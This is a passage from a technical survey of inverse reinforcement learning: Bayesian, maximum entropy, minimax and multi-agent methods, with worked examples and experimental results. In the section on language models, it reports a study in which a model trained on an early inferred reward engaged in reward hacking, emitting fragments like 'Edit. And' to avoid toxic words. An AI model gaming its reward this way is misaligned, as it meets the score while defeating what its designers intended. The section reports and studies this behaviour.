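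The result is a single set of weights, with no indication of how many others fit almost as well. In the two-action example, a learner that kept only the more probable candidate would take the first action at every β and never choose the safe option. However, the path model can be made Bayesian by adding a prior over the weights and using the model's formula as the likelihood. Ziebart and colleagues note that penalizing large weights already yields the peak of such a posterior.

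Their path model also makes different predictions from the Boltzmann likelihood. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann-rational driver at A has two equally good actions, so the separate route gets a probability of one half and the others get one quarter each. If drivers really use the three routes equally, a learner using the Boltzmann model with β = 1 will see the separate route chosen less often than predicted and wrongly infer that its reward is 0.69 lower than that of each other route.

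Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the reward depended on 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
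|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated routes clearly better than the alternatives, which is difficult when the drivers make mistakes. The maximum entropy model did best on both measures, though it beat the Boltzmann model by only about one percentage point in shared distance. It also gave a typical real route almost three times as much probability as the Boltzmann model did. The experiment compares two behaviour models, each with a single set of weights, so it doesn't test whether to keep a distribution over rewards. It also doesn't show which learned reward was closer to the drivers' own, which is unknown.

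### Demonstrators of unequal skill

Demonstrations often come from several people, some better at the task than others. Standard maximum entropy IRL treats them as one demonstrator. If each person contributes the same number of trajectories, the resulting policy earns only their average reward.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator i two parameters of its own. A bias εᵢ changes the reward that the demonstrator perceives, and a coefficient βᵢ sets how consistently it acts on that reward:

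rᵢ = (w + εᵢ) · φ

The weights w describe the true reward, which all the demonstrators share. A courier who overestimates the penalty for mud has a large bias, while one who knows the penalty but often takes the wrong path by accident has a low βᵢ.

IRLEED searches for the values of w, εᵢ and βᵢ that make all the demonstrations most probable. It adjusts each bias εᵢ until the model's feature counts match that demonstrator's. It adjusts the shared weights w by combining all the demonstrators' mismatches, each multiplied by βᵢ, so more consistent demonstrators have more influence. If the model's behavior scores higher than demonstrator i's under i's perceived reward, the method lowers βᵢ.

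IRLEED returns point estimates rather than a posterior, and Beliaev and Pedarsani don't guarantee that it finds the true reward. The likelihood depends only on the products βᵢ(w + εᵢ), so the learner could set the shared weights w to zero and explain each demonstrator's behaviour entirely by its bias εᵢ. To discourage this, the practical version penalises large biases, which works best when different demonstrators err in different directions. If every courier overestimates how bad mud is, the learner can keep the biases smallest by treating the shared exaggeration as part of the true reward.

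Beliaev and Pedarsani compared IRLEED with maximum entropy IRL in a simulated gridworld. They created groups of five demonstrators at 121 combinations of bias and consistency, and repeated each combination 100 times. IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average, and the advantage was largest when demonstrators acted consistently on biased rewards. In one example, the demonstrators visited one corner too often, and maximum entropy IRL overvalued it. IRLEED removed most of that error.

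For larger tasks, IRLEED builds on inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), which learns one action-value function that represents both a reward and a policy. IRLEED was also compared with ILEED, an earlier method that estimates each demonstrator's expertise but imitates actions without modelling their consequences. The table shows results for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, when the methods learned only from recordings. A score of 1 equals the best demonstrator's return.

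| Demonstrators | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased and inconsistent | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Inconsistent only | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED beat its best demonstrator whenever the data were flawed, but gained nothing when they were clean. This test favoured IRLEED because the flaws came from the same kind of model that it assumes. A harder test combined recordings of a trained program and of people playing two Atari games. The human recordings differed from the simulator in colour and timing, and every method did poorly when trained on them alone. When trained on both sets, IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, while IQ scored 755 and 8,182.

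In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, IRLEED did better than IQ on a mixture of good, mediocre and very poor demonstrations, but worse than it did with only the good demonstrations. Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the recovered reward only in the gridworld, so the better policies in the larger experiments don't establish that the rewards were more accurate.

### Larger problems

PolicyWalk has to keep track of an optimal policy for every reward it visits, which becomes expensive in large environments. Going in the other direction is much cheaper. If the learner starts from optimal action values, one subtraction gives the reward that produces them:

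R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)]

For the courier, stepping onto the bridge has an action value of 9, and the best action from there is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for the step is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this calculation in a sampler called ValueWalk, which scales better than PolicyWalk and also works in continuous spaces. The calculation is simple enough that the learner can also work out which direction raises the posterior probability, so the sampler moves less randomly.

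*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with variational inference. The learner picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts one of them until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each action value, along with the correlations between them, and derives a distribution over rewards from these. This is much faster than a random walk, but it can only approximate the posterior with the shapes the family allows, which here are Gaussian.

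They compared QVIRL with two other methods in 100 random gridworlds of 64 cells. ValueWalk served as the reference, and AVRIL is an earlier variational method by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar that keeps a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the action values. Each method received five demonstrations of five steps. If a method's uncertainty is accurate, its 90% intervals should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is that of an optimal one. The cautious policy maximises the average return over the worst 10% of outcomes under the posterior.

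| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Return, average reward | Return, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

AVRIL was badly overconfident, and acting on its average reward was worse than acting at random. QVIRL came close to the reference posterior, but its cautious policy was only slightly better than its ordinary one in bad cases. Under the reference posterior, the cautious policy scored 49.7 in the worst 10% of cases, against 49.0 for the ordinary policy, and its average score was about 17 points lower. The demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, as the model assumes, so these intervals show that the approximation is accurate, but not that the behaviour model would suit real people.

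Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on the raw pixels of two Atari games, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had managed. From 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ. The distribution over rewards brought no higher score, but it made the demonstrator's unseen actions much easier to predict, and the learner can use it to choose what to ask next. When the learner could choose the starting points for further demonstrations in the gridworlds, QVIRL improved almost as quickly as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests.

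Other work extends the posterior to demonstrators with different rewards. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, don't fix the number of rewards in advance. Their sampler assigns each trajectory to a new group or an existing one, favoring large groups whose reward explains the trajectory well. It then adjusts each group's reward and repeats both steps.

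The sampler correctly grouped all 20 trajectories from two kinds of demonstrator, one that sought red objects and avoided blue ones and one that did the reverse. The recovered rewards were less accurate. With weight vectors scaled to length 1, they were on average 1.36 from the true rewards, almost as far as two perpendicular vectors are from each other (1.41). A single maximum entropy reward had an error of 1.19, but this was measured against only the closer of the two true rewards.

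With three kinds of demonstrator, the sampler found the right number of groups but often put trajectories in the wrong one. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the demonstrators who wanted blue could only avoid red and behaved much like some of the others.

Katupilla and Lakshminath also divided the trajectories among several processors. Eight processors ran the sampler 4.79 times as fast as one, but the accuracy of the grouping fell from 0.80 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each processor adjusted the rewards slightly differently, so the merging step treated copies of the same group as separate groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest updating all the rewards in one place to prevent this.

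### Language models as demonstrators

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian IRL to infer what a language model's training rewarded. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to produce less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the true reward. The learner received pairs of continuations for the same prompt, one from the model before this training and one from after. It treated the continuation from after training as preferred, using a Boltzmann likelihood with two options, and kept a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a linear reward.

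The recovered reward was higher for the right continuation in about 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters, and in about 77% for one with 8 billion. Bou and colleagues also added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tested how well different measures separated the altered cases from the clean ones. The spread of the posterior scored 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while the average reward scored 0.63 to 0.71 and the toxicity classifier did little better than chance.

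They then trained the original model on the average reward. The learner had received its data in five rounds, and the posterior after the first round led to *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well in a way its designers didn't want. The model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". The averages from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Averaging gives the best expected result under the posterior, but it can't correct a posterior that is a poor guide to the true reward. Accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because a learner with one round of data judged 76.0% of pairs correctly and one with all five judged 75.2% correctly.

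*X-KD* (Cai and Yuan, 2026) applies AVRIL to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Besides imitating the large model, the small model is trained to keep its action values consistent with a reward inferred from the large model's behaviour. With the smallest student, the summarisation score rose from 13.62 to 13.81 and the translation score from 26.61 to 26.73, while accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 12.35%. These gains are small, and they can't show whether the inferred reward was right. There was also no true reward to compare it with, because the large models were trained on example answers instead of a reward.

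## Can a learner do well without modelling the demonstrator's errors?

A Bayesian learner has to assume something about how the demonstrator makes mistakes, and it becomes overconfident if it assumes too much skill. A learner can avoid this problem, without explaining the behaviour, by treating the demonstrator's results as a minimum standard and looking for a policy that meets that standard under every reward the learner considers possible.

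In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a learner that searches for a policy whose expected feature counts match the demonstrator's, so it earns the same value as the demonstrator whatever the feature weights are. But as Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), this means that when the demonstrator does badly, the learner does almost as badly.

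### A game against the worst reward

Syed and Schapire's answer is minimax apprenticeship learning. Let μ(π) be the list of expected feature counts for a policy π, μ_E the same list for the demonstrator, and w the unknown weights. The learner looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the demonstrator in the worst case:

v\* = max_π min_w [w · μ(π) − w · μ_E]

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The learner may use a mixed policy, which means it draws one ordinary policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. The number v\* is the *game value*.

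The game value is never negative. In a zero-sum game of this kind, the value is the same whichever player moves first, so suppose the opponent picks the weights first. The learner then knows the reward and can follow an optimal policy for it, which earns at least as much as the demonstrator's policy.

Suppose there are two features and the demonstrator's totals are (2, 1). The learner can achieve X = (3, 2) or Y = (5, 0). X exceeds the demonstrator's totals by 1 on both features, so its advantage is 1 under any weights. Y is 3 higher on the first feature but 1 lower on the second. If the learner plays Y with probability p and X otherwise, its worst-case advantage is 1 − 2p, which is largest when p = 0. The minimax learner therefore picks X, and the value of the game is 1.

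The learner can make this choice without estimating the weights or explaining why the demonstrator settled for (2, 1). But it must know that more of each feature is never bad, which Syed and Schapire describe as having the right "sign" for each feature. If the second feature had a weight of −1 and the first had a weight of 0, X would score −2, which is worse than the demonstrator's −1.

A designer who is unsure whether a feature raises or lowers the reward can include both the feature and its negative. But any gain on one is then an equal loss on the other, so if every feature has a negative, the game value is zero and the learner can guarantee no loss only by copying the demonstrator's feature counts exactly.

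### Solving the game

An environment with 20 states and four actions has about a trillion deterministic policies, so a learner cannot solve the game by listing them. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), avoids the list:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find an optimal policy for the current weights, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.
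3. Compare that policy's feature counts with the demonstrator's.
4. Shrink the weight of each feature, most where the policy compares best, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, and return a mixed policy that picks one of the policies found, each with equal probability.

In the example, each feature starts with a weight of one half, and X and Y tie at 2.5. If the learner tries Y first, the weight shifts towards the second feature, which Y neglects, and X becomes the better policy. X's advantage is the same on both features, so the weights stop moving and the learner picks X in every later round.

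With enough rounds and demonstrations, the resulting policy ψ has a guarantee that holds with high probability:

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v\* − ε

Here V is the true value, π_E is the demonstrator's policy and ε is a margin of error chosen in advance. The guarantee sets no upper limit on how well the learner can do.

The theorem's guarantee requires a lot of data. With three features and a discount factor of 0.9, values can range from −10 to 10. To keep the error within 1 with 95% confidence, about 4,450 rounds and 8,600 demonstrations are enough, if we ignore approximation errors. With 300 features, the figures rise to about 23,100 rounds and 16,900 demonstrations. They grow slowly because they depend on the logarithm of the number of features.

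The guarantee covers the policy's value but not the reward. MWAL's final weights are the opponent's moves, not an estimate of what the demonstrator wants. In the example, the second feature gets more weight only because Y did badly on it. The learner therefore recovers no reward that it could use in a new environment.

### Learning from bad drivers

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove as fast as possible and ignored collisions, and the other drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road. The table compares MWAL with Abbeel and Ng's method.

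| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced the results of both demonstrators, including the bad one's crashes.

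Nobody can drive faster than the fast demonstrator, so an opponent who puts all the weight on speed can hold the learner's advantage to zero. The theorem therefore guaranteed only that MWAL would match this demonstrator, but MWAL also halved the collisions. With the bad demonstrator, MWAL's results were the same as with no demonstrator, so the good driving came from the feature signs, which already encoded that speed is good and crashes are bad. Syed and Schapire report driving behaviour but no true reward, so the experiment doesn't measure regret.

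### Between the worst case and the average

Now suppose a Bayesian learner assigns probability 0.9 to the weights (1, 0) and 0.1 to (0, 1). Under these probabilities, Y earns 4.5 on average and X earns 2.9, so the learner picks Y. If the second weights are true, Y earns 0, which is 1 less than the demonstrator. The minimax learner would pick X even if the first weights had a probability of 0.999. The better choice depends on how reliable the Bayesian learner's probabilities are, and those come from a model of the demonstrator's behaviour.

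Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two approaches. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (average result) + (1 − λ) × (average result in the worst cases)

The "worst cases" are a fixed share of the posterior, such as the worst 5%, and λ runs from 0 (most cautious) to 1 (ordinary Bayesian). Measured against the demonstrator's results, X scores 1 both on average and in the worst 5%, while Y averages 2.6 overall but −1 in the worst 5%. BROIL picks Y once λ exceeds 5/9. If the worst cases cover 20% of the posterior, Y gains 3 in half of them, so its worst-case average rises to 1. Y then ties with X at λ = 0 and scores higher at any larger λ.

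Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with maximum entropy IRL and LPAL, a linear-programming successor to MWAL, on a grid of white and red cells. A single demonstration suggested that red was worse than white, but not by how much, and it didn't cover a corner from which the shortest way out crossed red cells. LPAL always avoided red, but it also tried to match the demonstration's feature counts, which made its policy partly random and sometimes slow to reach the exit. BROIL did better than both, but Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised for, so the test doesn't show which policy would do best if that posterior were misleading.

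### A direct comparison

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) tests Bayesian methods and MWAL on the same demonstrations. The demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational, with β ranging from 1 to 21, so some were very noisy and others nearly optimal. They acted in random decision processes and in random mazes where each move succeeded 70% of the time. Loss was the shortfall from optimal value, summed over all states, and results were averaged over 100 generated environments.

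Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis compared five methods. The first was a new Bayesian sampler that estimated the reward and β together, and the second also estimated the rewards the demonstrator had received along the way. The others were a version of Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, Ng and Russell's linear program, and MWAL. The paper plots the losses but doesn't tabulate them, so the table gives their order relative to the demonstrator.

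| Method | Loss compared with the demonstrator's |
|---|---|
| Sampler for reward and β | Consistently lower, even with near-optimal demonstrators |
| Sampler that also estimates received rewards | Sometimes lower, but less consistently |
| MWAL | Close to the demonstrator's, never better |
| Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood | No better on average, and often much worse |
| Ng and Russell's linear program | No better on average, and often much worse |

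Longer demonstrations helped the two new samplers much more than the other methods. The relative results stayed the same as the number of states grew.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suggest that MWAL did no better than the demonstrator because planning for the worst case made it too conservative. Their choice of features offers a more specific explanation. They gave MWAL one feature per state, counting discounted visits to it. Across all states, these visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) under every policy, so a policy that visits one state more must visit others less. No policy can therefore beat the demonstrator on every feature, and the game value is zero. To guarantee no loss, MWAL had to visit each state as often as the demonstrator did. The experiment shows how MWAL performs when the features don't indicate which states are good, but not how it would compare when they do.

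The test also suited the new samplers, because the demonstrators followed the behaviour model the samplers assumed. But a suitable behaviour model was not enough, since Ramachandran and Amir's method also assumes Boltzmann-rational choices and did badly. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis blame its restrictive prior, and also criticise its likelihood for omitting the denominator that depends on the reward. Reviewers objected that counting every state equally might bias the loss. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis replied that the first sampler's policies were better throughout.

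Two later papers are consistent with the result, but neither is an independent check, because Dimitrakakis co-wrote both. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) again found that the sampler could beat noisy demonstrators, with MWAL among the baselines. When the demonstrators had different rewards, a version that modelled those differences did better still. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2014) included the 2011 sampler and MWAL in a larger comparison. The paper's own two methods, which keep only the most probable estimate, beat most of the others without being given the transition probabilities.

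The two families also overlap mathematically. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) shows that MWAL is equivalent to finding the most probable reward under a uniform prior and an unusual likelihood. This likelihood scores a reward by taking its optimal policy and finding the feature on which that policy compares worst with the demonstrator. In the example, every reward that favours the second feature leads to X and gets the same top score. The "most probable" reward therefore leads to a safe policy but need not explain the demonstrator's choices.

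### Learning from rankings

A learner can also improve on a poor demonstrator by learning which of its attempts were better. T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, fits a reward to demonstrations that someone has ranked. Suppose a courier crosses mud three times one morning, twice the next and once on the third, and a person ranks each morning above the one before. A penalty for mud explains this ranking, and a policy optimised under that penalty can avoid mud entirely, although the courier never did.

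D-REX, from 2020, does not need a person to rank trajectories. Huo, Wang and Xu explain in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (2023) that it trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then replaces some of the policy's actions with random ones. It assumes that more randomness makes the results worse, so it ranks trajectories with less randomness higher.

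Huo and colleagues object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, not how far apart they are. Their method, LERP, uses the size of the difference to weight each comparison, and it outperformed earlier methods of this kind on Atari games and simulated robots. LERP also reintroduces a model of the demonstrator's errors. Huo and colleagues assume that the demonstrator misjudges rewards by a random amount, and the noise distribution they choose leads to the Boltzmann-rational model.

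A Bayesian method can also use rankings. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) infers a posterior from preferences between demonstrated trajectories, then trains a policy that balances average and worst-case results, as BROIL does.

### Declaring how bad each demonstrator is

A ranking helps little when demonstrators are equally good overall but skilled at different things. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead require an upper bound on how much each demonstrator loses compared with an optimal policy. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss stays within its bound. These rewards form a *feasible reward set*, and the learner needs no probability model of how mistakes happen.

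The earlier demonstrator has totals (2, 1). If the first feature has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the best available policy is X when w is below one half and Y when it is above. The demonstrator scores 1 less than X and 4w − 1 less than Y.

| Declared bound on the loss | Weights that remain |
|---|---|
| 3 | All |
| 2 | w ≤ 0.75 |
| 1 | w ≤ 0.5 |
| 0.5 | None |

With a bound of 1, X is optimal under every remaining reward, so the learner finds the best policy even though the demonstrator never followed it. With a bound of 2, the learner still can't choose between X and Y. A second demonstrator can rule out rewards at the other end of the range. For example, one with totals of (4, 0) and a declared bound of 1 rules out any w below one third.

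Kim and colleagues prove two results about when the set narrows to rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal. The first requires some mixture of the demonstrators to behave almost like the optimal policy and have small declared losses. The second doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, but for every wrong reward there must be a demonstrator whose bound is almost exact under a correct reward and whose loss would exceed that bound under the wrong one. The example with a bound of 1 satisfies this second condition. The learner therefore needs quite accurate bounds on the demonstrators' losses, even though it no longer needs to know why they err.

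A constant reward always stays in the set. To choose a more useful one, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline known to be worse, such as a policy that acts at random.

They tested the method on a grid of 400 cells with 20 portals. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal, and in the other, each knew only one portal. The score is how much the truly optimal policy appears to lose under the recovered reward, so lower is better.

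| Demonstrators | Method | Score with 1 demonstrator | Score with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is the better test of learning without an optimal demonstrator. Maximum entropy IRL barely improved there, because it gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them ignored most of the portals. The maximum entropy method used β = 1 for every demonstrator, so the experiment doesn't show how the feasible-set method compares with Beliaev and Pedarsani's IRLEED, which estimates each demonstrator's bias and consistency. The score also doesn't measure how much true reward a newly trained policy would earn, so it isn't a measure of regret.

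Kim and colleagues also adapted the method to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools, and each of up to five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The researchers measured how often the learned model scored a perfect answer above one that was nearly right. The model learned with the feasible-set method did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

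In practice, each demonstrator's loss may be unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds on it and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This monitoring requires evidence of what good performance is, which the demonstrations alone do not supply.

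## What changes when the demonstrators are playing with or against each other?

Suppose two players choose at the same time. One picks a row of the table below and the other picks a column. Each entry is what the row player gains and the column player loses.

| | Column's first action | Column's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row's first action | 3 | −1 |
| Row's second action | −1 | 1 |

In equilibrium, each player uses its first action one third of the time. Both of the row player's actions then earn 1/3 on average, so it has no reason to prefer either. It keeps to these proportions because the column player could exploit any other mixture.

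Suppose a learner ignores the column player and treats the row player as a lone Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1. It sees the second action twice as often as the first and infers that the second is worth ln 2, about 0.69, more. Watching more rounds would only make it more certain of this mistaken estimate. If the learner later takes over as the row player and the column player commits to its first action, the row player's first action earns 3 and its second earns −1. Acting on the inferred preference therefore earns 4 points less than choosing the first action.

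If the learner assumes exact optimality instead of Boltzmann choice, it no longer infers the false preference. It infers instead that the two actions are equally good, which is true only against the column player's old policy. If it chose each action half the time, it would lose 2 points on average.

An equilibrium-based learner uses both players' behaviour. Call the unknown payoffs a and b in the first row and c and d in the second. The row player is willing to mix only if its two actions earn the same against the column player's mixture, so a + 2b = c + 2d. The column player's willingness to mix gives a + 2c = b + 2d. Together, these equations force b = c and a − b = 2(d − b), so every matrix that explains the play has the form

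s + t × [[2, 0], [0, 1]]

The true matrix has shift s = −1 and t = 2. Only the sign of t affects which action is better. If t is positive, the row player gains when the two choices match, and if it is negative, the row player gains when they differ. Both signs lead to the same equilibrium, so the learner can't determine the sign from the recorded play and has to rely on its prior. If it picks the wrong sign, it again chooses the second row and loses 4 points, even though its model of the players is correct.

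Leaving out the other players is sometimes reasonable. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* gives the example of a stock market with many traders, whose individual moves largely cancel out, so each trader can treat the rest as a random environment. But in a market with a few dominant traders, each has to consider how the others will respond.

### A prior with equilibrium constraints

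Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, turn this reasoning into a method for Markov games with many states. The learner receives both players' complete policies and the transition probabilities. It starts from a Gaussian prior over r, the list of player 1's rewards for every state and pair of actions. The prior has a mean μ, which is the learner's best guess at each reward, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the rewards are related. The learner then solves a quadratic program:

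minimise ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

subject to two conditions in every state:

- Player 1 cannot raise its value by switching to any single action while player 2 keeps its policy.
- Player 2 cannot lower player 1's value by switching to any single action while player 1 keeps its policy.

These conditions hold exactly when the observed policies form a minimax equilibrium, in which each player does as well as it can against a best-responding opponent. With both policies fixed, every value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the conditions are linear in r. The program is therefore convex, and standard software can solve it efficiently.

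The solution is the equilibrium-consistent reward closest to the prior mean. The table shows the results of applying the program to the opening game, with a prior in which the four payoffs are independent and equally uncertain.

| Prior mean | Recovered payoffs (a, b, c, d) | Choice against column's first action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a, 0 for the rest | 0.82, −0.09, −0.09, 0.36 | First row, earns 3 |
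| 1 for b, 0 for the rest | −0.09, 0.45, 0.45, 0.18 | Second row, earns −1 |
| 0 for all four | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No preference |

The observed behaviour was identical in both cases, but the first recovered matrix has a Pearson correlation of 1 with the true matrix, and the second has a correlation of −1.

The method is Bayesian, but unlike Ramachandran and Amir's, it returns only the most probable reward, not a distribution. It also differs in allowing no mistakes, because a reward has likelihood 1 if the observed policies are its unique equilibrium and 0 if they are not an equilibrium at all. A more realistic model lets both players err, as *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) does when it works out which noisy play determines a single payoff matrix.

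As in single-agent IRL, a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, so the program returns an answer even when the players are far from an equilibrium. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) estimates the whole feasible set of payoffs instead of choosing one candidate.

Lin, Beling and Cogill also point out that players in a game often randomise, so any finite record of their play gives only an estimate of their policies. The constraints nevertheless treat those policies as exact. This problem doesn't arise with an optimal lone agent whose policy is deterministic, because the learner needs to see each choice only once.

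### Five ways two players might choose

In a zero-sum game, the minimax equilibrium is a natural assumption. When the players' interests partly overlap, "equilibrium" can mean several things, and the method has to assume which one the players reached. Lin, Adams and Beling develop a separate method for each of five possibilities, which they call solution concepts.

The Stag Hunt, a standard game about cooperation, separates some of them. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 2. A hunter who hunts hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

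| Solution concept | What the learner assumes | Fits both hunting stag? | Fits both hunting hare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | The players maximise their total reward, even at one player's expense | Yes | No |
| Adversarial equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which neither player is worse off if the other switches | No | Yes |
| Coordination equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium that gives each player its highest possible reward | Yes | No |
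| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | The Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward | Yes | No |

Suppose a learner sees both hunters go after hare every day and assumes a coordination equilibrium. It must conclude that neither hunter could get more from any other outcome, which rules out the true reward whatever the learner's prior. If it instead assumes an adversarial equilibrium, which is also a type of Nash equilibrium, the true reward remains possible.

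Lin, Adams and Beling reuse the quadratic program for the first three concepts and change only the constraints. A cooperative strategy requires that no joint action would raise the players' combined value. An adversarial equilibrium requires the usual Nash conditions, and also that neither player is harmed when the other deviates. In a zero-sum game, this extra condition follows from the Nash conditions, so adversarial and minimax equilibria are the same.

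The two utilitarian equilibria need a different approach. The learner can write linear conditions for the observed policies to be an equilibrium, but not for them to be the one with the highest total value, because it never sees the others. Lin, Adams and Beling therefore look for rewards that give the observed policies a high total value and leave the players little to gain by cooperating. They measure that gain by comparing the total value of the observed policies with what the players could achieve by cooperating for one step and then returning to those policies. A linear program balances the two aims and can also penalise rewards that are nonzero in many places.

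Ties in total reward can occur, although the paper states that a cooperative strategy and both utilitarian equilibria are unique in every game. In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach the same junction. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if both go straight, each loses 10. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Both have a total reward of zero, so choosing the equilibrium with the highest total doesn't determine which driver will swerve.

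### Results from two grid games

Lin, Adams and Beling tested four of the five methods on two small grid games in which two agents move at the same time and try to reach home. The agents have separate homes in the first game and share one in the second, where barriers also block some moves half the time. If the agents try to enter the same square, they usually bounce back. An agent earns 1 for getting home, which ends the game. In the coordination version, however, neither agent earns anything unless both arrive together.

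They compared each method with two others. Single-agent Bayesian IRL treats the other agent as part of the environment. Decentralised multi-agent IRL, which Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2012, assumes the agents play a Nash equilibrium. It recovers each agent's reward separately, favouring rewards that make the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives. The table gives the normalised root mean squared error, where 0 is perfect, for the first and second games.

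| How the agents played | Correct concept | Other agent ignored | Decentralised, Nash assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015 / 0.0002 | 0.061 / 0.060 | 0.104 / 0.106 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.409 / 0.319 | 0.085 / 0.083 |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 / below 0.0001 | 0.287 / 0.311 | 0.089 / 0.083 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | 0 / 0 | 0.271 / 0.283 | 0.104 / 0.103 |

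Assuming the correct solution concept gave the most accurate rewards in every case. Ignoring the other agent usually gave the least accurate rewards, but when the agents cooperated, wrongly assuming Nash play was even worse. In the first game, assuming Nash play gave an error of 0.104, compared with 0.061 for ignoring the other agent.

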